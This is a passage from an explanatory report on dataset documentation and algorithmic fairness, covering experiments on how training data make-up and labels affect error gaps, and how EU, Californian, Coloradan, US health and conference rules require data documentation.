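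Their own findings weaken the objection. If someone answers a question in one line without considering who could be harmed, little reflection is lost when a program writes that line instead. A program may also be better than a person at some checks, such as searching for duplicates like those in BookCorpus every time a dataset changes.

A program can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. For example, it might detect that a dataset contains few messages under five words, but not whether the curators removed them as spam or never collected them. A language model might then supply a plausible explanation where the correct entry is "unknown". Readers could mistake that guess for the curators' account, which would be worse than a blank field.

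Automation also creates work, because someone has to check the draft. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues warn that automated tools can hide decisions about what to include. For example, one Google system for organising datasets automatically excluded many that its designers considered uninteresting, and a person checking only the finished catalogue might never learn what was missing.

A reasonable compromise is to automate the parts that someone can check against the data or existing records, such as file formats, the number of items and the licence. A program could also point out contradictions, like the one in the NatCS paper. The curators would still write the purpose, the reasons for selection and the limitations, and confirm any demographic information.

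They would also need to start before the data exist, as McMillan-Major and Bender recommend. A program would have no dataset to describe at that stage, but it could still prompt the curators to say whose language they intend to collect and who might be missing. An experiment like Boyd's could test whether a few such questions make people reflect more than a form with 51 questions does.

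## Model experiments on whether the recorded information bears on fairness

None of the engineers in Boyd's experiment trained a model, so the experiment did not show whether the information in a datasheet affects a system's errors. To test this directly, researchers could give documentation to some developers but not others, have them all build systems from the same data, and compare how much each system's error rates differ between groups of people.

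Nobody appears to have published such a test. Seven searches up to December 2026, five of the preprint server arXiv and two of the web, found none. They didn't cover PubMed, an index of medical research, so they could have missed a study done in a hospital. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies of ways to make systems fairer by changing their data. Judging by the techniques it lists, none of them tested documentation, but the review's search terms didn't include the word "documentation".

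*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports a controlled experiment in which 16 people documented a model, half of them using software that prompted them. The researchers compared the resulting documents, not the errors of any system.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on warnings about bias rather than documentation. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's maths scores from the kind of personal details found on a job application. About 80% of the engineers did the task as a graded assignment on a university training course, and the others were freelancers. Each engineer's program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

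The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

| Training data | What else the engineers got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed sample | Nothing | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative sample | Nothing | Less biased predictions |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they were less erratic, not because they were less biased |
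| Skewed sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort when they had it. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects.

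A data statement would be more specific than the reminder, because it could show engineers who was missing from the sample. The summary doesn't mention any group receiving this information. The results still suggest that engineers may not act on documentation, since most of those who received written advice didn't follow it. But an engineer choosing between the two samples would need some description of them to pick the better one.

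The experts behind the Healthsheet disagreed about whether to record the demographics of the people who build a dataset or system, and the experiment also bears on this question. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. However, programs written by men tended to make similar mistakes to each other, so averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's program gave better results than averaging predictions from two men's programs.

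### How an average hides a gap

Even without a direct test, simple arithmetic shows why one recorded fact matters. Suppose a developer tests a diagnostic program on 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The program is wrong about 45 people in group A (5%) and 20 people in group B (20%). The overall error rate is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

A clinic then buys the program. Half its patients belong to group B, so its error rate is:

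0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

The program hasn't changed, and the gap between the groups is 15 percentage points in both places. The average has nearly doubled because the clinic has more of the patients for whom the program works badly.

The make-up of the test set would have alerted the clinic. A data statement records it under "language user demographic", or patient demographic in a medical version. A clinic that knows about the 90/10 split can see that the 6.5% error rate mostly reflects group A. It can also work out how little it knows about its own patients, whose expected error rate could be anywhere from about 3.6% (if none of the 65 errors were in group B) to 32.5% (if all of them were).

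To get from that range to 12.5%, someone needs a record of each person's group, which many medical datasets lack.

Even then, a rate from a small group is imprecise. If group B has 20 errors among 100 people, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard checks often flag noise in small groups as unfairness and miss real differences in larger ones. It instead proposes a statistical test that accounts for each group's size. The test needs those sizes, which is a good reason for a data statement to give counts.

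### Sex balance in chest X-rays

The make-up of the training data can affect a model's errors. Chest X-rays are well suited to studying this because several large public collections record each patient's sex. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to detect 14 conditions using a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women.

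The researchers used 48,568 images in each training set and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, so that only the ratio of men to women changed. They ran the experiment 20 times, then confirmed the pattern with two other kinds of neural network and a second image collection, CheXpert. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

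Programs trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when women made up 25% of the training data, average performance on women was significantly lower than with an equal split. Programs trained on an equal split did about as well on each sex as programs trained on that sex alone.

More recent studies mostly agree. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared training on men, on women and on everybody in CheXpert, and found that training on everybody usually gave the best results. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a program did better on men in three collections, with smaller gaps in the two where the numbers of men and women were more even. This evidence is weaker because the collections also differ in other ways.

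But balance doesn't always close the gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, studied the same two collections as Larrazabal and colleagues. Some patients in the NIH collection had a single image and one had 184, so a few people could dominate the training. Weng and colleagues kept one image per patient and trained programs on sets of patients that were 0%, 50% or 100% women.

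The ratio of men to women in the training data often affected how well the programs performed, but for some diseases they did better on one sex whatever the ratio. In the NIH collection, programs were better at detecting a collapsed lung in men even when every training image came from a woman, but in CheXpert they were better at detecting it in women. A biological difference between the sexes should have had the same effect in both collections.

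Weng and colleagues also tested the theory that breast tissue makes women's lungs harder to see. They cut off the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. Then they trained programs on one collection and tested them on the other. The large gap for collapsed lungs appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. Something about the NIH images or labels therefore seems to cause the large gap, and a count of men and women wouldn't reveal it.

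Wrong labels are one possible cause. Software produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and such software can mistake "no change from previous" for a healthy result. Developers would at least have known where to look for the cause if a data statement had explained the labelling method and given the number of images per patient.

Recorded attributes also make better tests possible. In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues complained that MIMIC-CXR, another large X-ray collection, didn't give patients' sex. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) could use sex, age and race for the same collection. The researchers built test sets with equal numbers of patients from each group and the same rate of disease in each, so that a difference in scores would be due to the program rather than to different disease rates.

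### Skin tone

Adding images of darker skin to the training data can narrow the gap in how well dermatology programs perform on light and dark skin. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues showed this in 2022 with Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 pictures balanced between light and dark skin. Existing programs did worse on dark skin, but further training on images from the set closed the gap. The result is encouraging, but it is limited because the test images came from the same small set.

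Recording skin tones doesn't ensure that anyone uses them well. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, gave two AI agents a version of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of more than 17,000 skin images with a column for skin tone. They asked each agent to build a program that separates malignant from benign lesions, then tested the programs on Daneshjou and colleagues' images. Each agent made seven attempts with each of four sets of instructions.

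The agent AIDE never used the skin-tone column when the instructions didn't mention fairness, or when they said only to be fair towards skin tone. When Richter and colleagues specified the gap they wanted to minimise, three of AIDE's seven programs included steps meant to reduce it. When they also suggested methods, all seven did, often by giving more weight to images of less common skin tones.

The gap still didn't shrink. The programs often performed close to chance on the darkest skin, and giving extra weight to the same few images added no new information. A program built by human experts had a much smaller gap. The experts had removed duplicate and poor-quality images and chosen the version of their model that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

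The agents ran on older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so their failure to use the column may be weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The limits of reweighting probably still apply, since they come from the data.

### Accents and dialects

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, published by Allison Koenecke and colleagues in 2020, tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it comes from differences in pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

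The study didn't vary the training data, and outsiders couldn't see whose voices the companies had used. A shortage of Black speakers is a likely explanation, and a data statement for each system's training data would have let the researchers check it.

Later work at Google supports that explanation. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), Shefali Garg and colleagues trained a program to pick out recordings that were probably in African American English. Training a speech recogniser further on those recordings reduced the error gap between African American English and mainstream American English by 38.5%, without making the recogniser worse for mainstream speakers. A gap of 16 percentage points would fall to about 10.

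Changing the mix of speakers in the training data doesn't always matter. In 2021, Mahault Garnerin, Solange Rossato and Laurent Besacier trained a speech recogniser on recordings of people reading audiobooks and varied the shares of men and women. The recogniser was fairly robust to the change. Its performance depended more on how closely the individual speakers in the training data matched those in the test, which a table of demographic totals can't capture.

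Balancing a dataset can also leave a system with less training data. A developer with 900 recordings from one group and 100 from another could balance them by discarding 800 from the larger group, but the recogniser would then have only 200 to learn from. The gap between two groups' error rates can also shrink only because the system gets worse for the group it served better, which researchers call levelling down. If that group's error rate rose from 5% to 18% while the other's stayed at 20%, the gap would fall from 15 percentage points to 2.

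### Missing people compared with wrong labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) challenges the emphasis on who is in the training data. The researchers altered the training data from seven datasets in two ways. In one set of experiments, they removed some or all of a disadvantaged group. In another, they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, as if doctors had missed those cases. They then tested the models on unaltered data.

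The table gives their results for two kinds of medical image. Each figure is the gap in detection rates, in percentage points. A gap of 6 means that for every 100 people with a condition in each group, the program detects six fewer in the disadvantaged group.

| Change to the training data | None | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed women's chest X-rays | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Changed women's positive labels to negative | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
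| Removed images of dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Changed positive labels for dark skin to negative | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |

Wrong labels did far more damage than leaving people out of the data. With the skin images, the gap grew only slightly even when the training data had no dark skin, and that increase could be chance. The other five datasets, which cover subjects such as income and criminal justice, gave similar results, except that removing every woman from an income dataset increased the gap between the sexes from 8 points to 21.

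Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation, but the X-ray results only partly support this. An increase from 1 point to 6 is small compared with 48, but a hospital would have good reason to care about five more missed diagnoses per 100 ill women.

Larrazabal and colleagues replaced women's images with men's, so the programs learned more about men as they learned less about women. Ceccon and colleagues removed women's images without adding any, and this difference could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Ceccon and colleagues also measured detection rates instead of AUC.

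The researchers also claim that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. Leaving it out reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, but most of the reductions were small compared with the variation between runs, and only one was more than twice the standard deviation. They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend saving those data for testing.

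Developers can't yet predict from a dataset's description how large a gap will be. *Position* (2026) argues that attempts to improve fairness remain trial and error without a theory connecting data features to model behaviour.

### A label that understated illness

The algorithm that Alderman and colleagues describe shows how much harm a label can do in practice. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need and didn't use race. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

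Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A developer who tested it against actual costs would therefore have found little wrong, even though those costs understated Black patients' needs.

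The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

A table of patient demographics would be identical for both models, since the patients were the same. Adding more Black patients wouldn't have fixed the first model, because their costs would also have understated their needs. The useful entries in a data statement would be the definition of the label and a warning that costs understate Black patients' needs. The definition alone might not be enough, because a developer would also need to know about the difference in spending.

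### Do annotators' demographics predict their labels?

Data statements describe annotators partly because background may affect how people label. The evidence that demographics predict individual labels is mixed.

In 2023, Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 people who matched the US population by age, sex and race. The tasks included rating how offensive or polite a text was. They found that people's backgrounds, including education, significantly affected their judgments.

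In 2022, Laura Biester and colleagues mostly found no statistically significant differences between men and women in four existing language datasets. In 2024, Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier estimated in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that annotators' demographics, attitudes and behaviour accounted for less than 10% of the variation in subjective labels in existing datasets.

These results are compatible, because a large study can detect a real difference between the averages of two groups even when people within each group differ far more than the averages do. Knowing that an annotator is a 60-year-old woman may therefore help little in predicting how she will label a particular tweet.

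Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues tested this more directly. In 2023, they added components for demographic groups to a model that predicts annotators' labels for toxic comments, but its predictions didn't significantly improve. In a 2025 study of five labelling tasks, they trained large language models on annotators' demographics. The models improved, but mainly by learning the habits of particular annotators, and they learned little about how demographics relate to labels.

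Annotators' attitudes may matter more than their demographics for some tasks. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A standard list of age, gender and ethnicity would not record these attitudes.

Demographic totals are still useful for showing that nobody from an affected group took part. But these findings weaken the case for detailed profiles, like those in Kumar and colleagues' data statement, that put annotators' privacy at risk. If curators release each annotator's labels under a code instead of only the majority label, developers can study disagreement among annotators directly.

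### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues' other contribution is the Data Bias Profile, a short set of measurements that they suggest including in dataset documentation. It has three parts:

- **Representation:** the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. The NIH X-rays are 54% from men and 46% from women, which gives 0.08.
- **Label bias:** how much better a trained model separates positive from negative cases when they come from the advantaged group. A large difference may mean that the other group's labels are unreliable.
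- **Proxies:** how well a program can work out someone's group from the rest of the data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For sex in the NIH X-rays, the score is 0.998.

Strong proxies can make label bias worse. If a program can identify which patients are women, it can learn that women tend to have negative labels and apply that pattern to new patients. In the experiments with changed labels, the gaps grew most in datasets with strong proxies.

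To check the measurements, Ceccon and colleagues added known amounts of each problem to their datasets. Each measurement generally changed when its own problem was added and stayed fairly steady when the other two were. The exception was COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where the label measurement barely changed.

They then compared two datasets from US census data. In Adult, which researchers use to predict income, the profile indicated strong proxies for marital status and considerable label bias. Folktables, which they used to predict employment, had weaker proxies for race and little sign of label bias. As expected from the profiles, the model trained on Adult was much less fair. Removing the strongest proxy made the Adult model much fairer but barely improved the Folktables model's fairness.

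This result is promising, but the researchers demonstrated it on two datasets they had already studied closely. They describe the profile as a prototype and give no thresholds for how much bias is too much. The profile also can't distinguish unfair labels from real differences between groups.

The profile might not have caught the problem with the health-cost algorithm either. Ceccon and colleagues changed labels at random within a group, which gave similar patients inconsistent labels and made them harder to separate. But Black patients' lower healthcare costs followed a more regular pattern, and a model could predict them well. Someone would still have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

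### How fairness researchers handle their own datasets

Much fairness research relies on a few public datasets, and handling them poorly can make its conclusions less reliable. In 2024, Jan Simson, Alessandro Fabris and Christoph Kern examined 280 experiments from 142 publications in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. They found that the experiments neglected some protected attributes, and that researchers often removed minorities from the data while preparing it and in many papers didn't fully explain how they had processed it. They also showed that choices about how to handle the data can change which method appears fairest.

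Ceccon and colleagues make similar simplifications in their study, although they describe them openly. They compare only Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and they combine everyone who isn't white into one group in Folktables. A program could work badly for Native Americans, for example, without much effect on the combined result.

Sometimes the documentation is wrong. German Credit, a dataset of bank loans from the 1970s, came with a table explaining its codes, and researchers used the dataset to compare men with women. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the table contained errors. One code actually covers both women who were not single and men who were, so researchers cannot reliably tell men from women in the data.

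*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides new datasheets and nutrition labels for German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. Doing the same for every dataset would have taken too much work, so the researchers designed a shorter "data brief" for the others. It lists details such as a dataset's sensitive attributes and earlier uses in fairness research.

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with a description of each and software that loads, prepares and splits the data in a standard way. Researchers who use the software don't have to reconstruct an earlier team's choices from a vague paragraph in a paper. But a mistake in the standard processing can spread to every study that uses it, so the reasons for each choice still need to be recorded.

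## Documentation required by laws, conferences and repositories

One engineer in Heger and colleagues' study complained that nobody rewarded paperwork. Laws and publishing rules can create an incentive by making documentation a condition of selling a system or publishing a paper. In 2026, however, Colorado repealed an AI law before it took effect, the European Union postponed its most detailed requirements, and the US government decided to drop a rule about software in health records.

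### The EU's technical files

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires them to examine where their training and test data came from, how the data were labelled and cleaned, what biases they may contain and what is missing. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

The EU AI Act requires the provider to describe the data in a technical file. The Act's list of what the file must contain uses the word "datasheets" and includes how the provider obtained and selected the data, which is the closest requirement in EU law to a curation rationale. The file must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups, though the Act sets no fixed list of demographic attributes. The provider must describe the labelling procedure but does not have to say who the annotators were.

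This file goes to national authorities and to the independent bodies that assess some products, but not to the public. Organisations that deploy the system get instructions, which include facts about the data and about accuracy for particular groups only where appropriate. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

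None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The European Union's amending regulation also lets smaller companies use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to write. How much these companies record about their data will depend on that form.

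Under the Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information it will hand over. Those who release a component publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless it is a general-purpose model. This gap would matter in a case like DiseaseAlert, where the fault lay in a language-identification component that Big U's developers hadn't written. If that component had been free software, its makers wouldn't have had to tell Big U anything about their training text.

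### The EU's public summaries

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The duty applies wherever the company is based, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

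The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the languages, the websites that supplied the most scraped text, and any use of customers' data or synthetic data. Companies report sizes only in very broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so one company could have used up to 10,000 times as much text as another that ticked the same box.

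Companies don't have to break down who wrote the text or explain why they chose one source over another. The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and a list of sources is more useful for that than for checking for bias. The authorities can also get a confidential file that covers how the company selected its data and looked for biases. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to the same €15 million or 3% of turnover.

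### California's AB 2013

California has a similar rule for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size and role in the system, any cleaning, the dates of collection, and whether they contain personal information. The topics don't include the demographics of the people in the data or of the annotators.

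In the text of AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, "training" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning a system, so the law covers test data.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't name an enforcement agency either, and that it is unclear whether a description like "a large corpus of internet text" would be enough to comply. A legislative committee's analysis pointed to the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce AB 2013.

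Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn California's AI data disclosure law. It argues that the law compels speech and that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals. California replies that the required summaries are factual product information, which people can use to compare systems and work out where biases might come from. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law still applies.

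Secrecy is a stronger objection to what AB 2013 requires than to what a data statement contains. A list of data suppliers could be valuable to a competitor. The ages and dialects of the speakers in a dataset would usually reveal much less and be more useful to someone worried about bias, but the law doesn't require them.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI would have gone further. In February 2026, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues described it as requiring data cards. On 14 May, the governor signed a narrower law to replace it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless another xAI lawsuit delays it.

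The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. The developer must give each deployer a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, and the categories of data used to train it, "to the extent known". The developer doesn't have to say why it chose the data or how many people from each group the data include, and it can withhold trade secrets. It must keep its records for at least three years.

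Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and the new law drops the old one's annual impact assessments.

Bender and Friedman argued in 2018 that citizens need data statements or something similar to properly challenge a government's automated decision. In Colorado, a rental applicant rejected partly because of a software score must get a plain explanation within 30 days, and can then request the types and sources of personal data used. An applicant who had recently moved to the United States might learn that the software had her income wrong, but probably not that its training data included hardly anyone else who had recently moved there.

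### US rules on predictive tools in health records

The US rule closest to a data statement is about to be removed. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. From January 2025, the rule required developers to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied as part of certified software, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes these facts as an AI "model card".

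The rule that ONC (2024) adopted required developers of certified health software to disclose who qualified for the training data, how well the data represented different demographic groups, and how relevant the data were to the place where staff would use the tool. It did not require them to disclose annotators' backgrounds. A hospital with many elderly patients could use these disclosures to check whether the developer had trained a sepsis alert on data from similar patients. Developers who didn't comply risked losing their certification.

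ONC abolished the requirement in a final rule on 26 October 2026, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, except for some provisions that start on 1 January. The rule's stated aim is to reduce the burden on developers and healthcare providers. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the savings at $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, including the removal of 14 other requirements, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

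Hospitals can still demand the same facts when they negotiate a contract. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

### Conference rules and Croissant-RAI

Conferences have a simpler penalty, which is refusing to publish a paper. The main language-research conferences have authors state on a checklist whether their paper reports the languages and demographic groups in the data, how they recruited and paid annotators, and the annotators' basic demographics. Authors may answer "no" and explain why. Organisers can reject a paper without review for careless or misleading answers, but a missing data statement isn't grounds for rejection.

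NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has required documentation for papers in its datasets track since 2021, and authors can choose the format, such as a datasheet or a data statement. In 2025 it also required a file in Croissant, a standard format that lets software find and load a dataset, and organisers could reject a new dataset that lacked one. Repositories such as Hugging Face generate the basic file automatically, so authors could meet the 2025 requirement without describing the language users or annotators.

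The missing topics have a place in an extension, Croissant-RAI, where the letters stand for "responsible AI". Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, designed it because existing formats consist mostly of ordinary prose, which software has trouble processing. They met every two weeks with people from different fields, compared eight existing tools and vocabularies, and settled on five uses:

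- describing a dataset's life cycle, from its purpose to its maintenance
- recording how people or programs labelled it
- documenting data that communities create together, such as Wikidata
- checking safety and fairness
- showing that a dataset complies with laws such as the AI Act

Each fact goes under a standard name, with separate entries for annotators' demographics and the number of labels per item, for example. A search engine could then find every speech dataset that describes its annotators' demographics, wherever its creators published it. A repository could also refuse any upload that leaves that entry blank. This could work well, given that Rondina and colleagues found information mostly where a repository's standard page had a place for it.

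But software can check only that an entry contains text, so the nearly empty entry from NatCS would pass. Croissant-RAI also has no separate entry for the demographics of the people in the data. A curator can list which sensitive attributes appear, such as age or gender, without saying how many people are in each group. Jain and colleagues tested the format by describing sample datasets with it, which showed that people can use it but not that it makes systems fairer.

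### How the rules compare with a data statement

The table compares these rules with the fields of a data statement that bear most directly on fairness.

| Rule or format | Curation rationale | Language varieties | Language user (or patient) demographic | Annotator demographic | Limitations | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file, from December 2027 | Origin and selection | Not listed | Representativeness, with no fixed attributes | Labelling procedure only | Biases and gaps | Authorities and assessors |
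| EU public summary | Sources, but not reasons | Yes | No breakdown by group | No | No | Everyone |
| California's AB 2013 | The data's role in the system | No | Only whether there is personal information | No | No | Everyone |
| Colorado's law, from January 2027 | No | No | Only categories of personal data | No | Yes, for the system | Deployers |
| US health-record rule, ending | Who was included and excluded | Not listed separately | Yes | No | Yes, for the tool | Users of the software |
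| Language-conference checklist | Not directly | Yes | Groups represented | Yes | Yes | Reviewers and, at some conferences, readers |
| Croissant-RAI | Collection process and intended uses | In the basic Croissant file | Only which attributes appear | Yes | Yes | Anyone with access to the file |

The two public summaries contain the least information about people, and the fullest legal description of the data, the EU technical file, is confidential. A patient group or journalist trying to find out whether a system suits a particular population would therefore learn little from either kind of document.

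None of the laws requires documentation of the annotators themselves, and only the EU technical file covers how they worked. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels did far more damage than leaving people out of the data, so a law that requires documentation of the data's sources but not of its labelling could miss the bigger problem.

### Whether mandates improve documentation

There is little evidence about the summaries required by law because they are so new. Popular AI looked at two from California. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's also names only broad groups. These summaries show how little two of the best-known developers thought they had to publish, but two are too few to show what most companies do.

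The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on what they disclose. The average score was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about. The researchers changed their questions and the list of companies between the two editions, so the fall doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive. Most of that period came before the new duties, so the scores can serve as a baseline for later comparison.

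Conference rules have a longer but mixed record. In 2019 NeurIPS began to expect authors to publish their code and introduced a reproducibility checklist. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to nearly 75%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, but it was large for one year. *Who Annotates in NLP* found no substantial immediate gain in reporting about annotators after the language conferences introduced their checklist in 2022. Code may be easier to require because authors already have it and reviewers can see at once whether it's there, whereas authors may never have collected details about their annotators.

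Even when dataset documentation is directly required, the answers can contain little detail. In 2024, Eshta Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed 60 datasets from the NeurIPS datasets track. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues discuss that study and one of Hugging Face, and report that the documentation varied greatly in completeness, with much less detail in social and ethical fields than in technical ones.

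Medicine has the most evidence. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomised trials that journal editors and trial specialists began developing in the 1990s. One item is the eligibility criteria for participants, which Bender and Friedman saw as the closest match to their own concerns.

In 2012, Lucy Turner and colleagues reviewed 50 evaluations of the CONSORT reporting checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the checklist did better on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how many reports properly explained how researchers hid the next treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients: about 45% in endorsing journals, compared with 22% elsewhere.

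That is progress, but more than half of the reports in the endorsing journals still left out the explanation. The journals also chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had stricter editors. Very few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences.

A randomised experiment by Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues (2019) avoids this problem. They worked with the journal *PLOS ONE*, which received almost 1,700 manuscripts on animal studies for the experiment and required a completed ARRIVE checklist for a randomly chosen group of them. No published paper in either group complied fully with the ARRIVE guidelines. The only checklist item that clearly improved was the description of the animals' housing and care, from 52% of papers to 74%. Completing the checklist evidently didn't lead most authors to change their papers.

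All these studies measure whether a report is complete, not whether doctors made better decisions or patients did better, let alone whether the benefits became more equal. CONSORT could plausibly lead to fairer results. A single trial is usually too small to show whether a treatment works less well for, say, poorer patients, but if many trials publish the same demographic details, researchers can pool them to check. Bender and Friedman expected data statements to bring a similar benefit, which would depend on writers using comparable categories.

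### What happened after Gender Shades

The best-known case of a system becoming fairer after disclosure involved published error rates, not documentation. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

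Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months later and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
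| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions that performed much better. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data for its new version. Amazon and Kairos, which weren't named in the first audit, still had error rates similar to those it reported, which suggests that public embarrassment made a difference. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so their software may have improved less on other faces.

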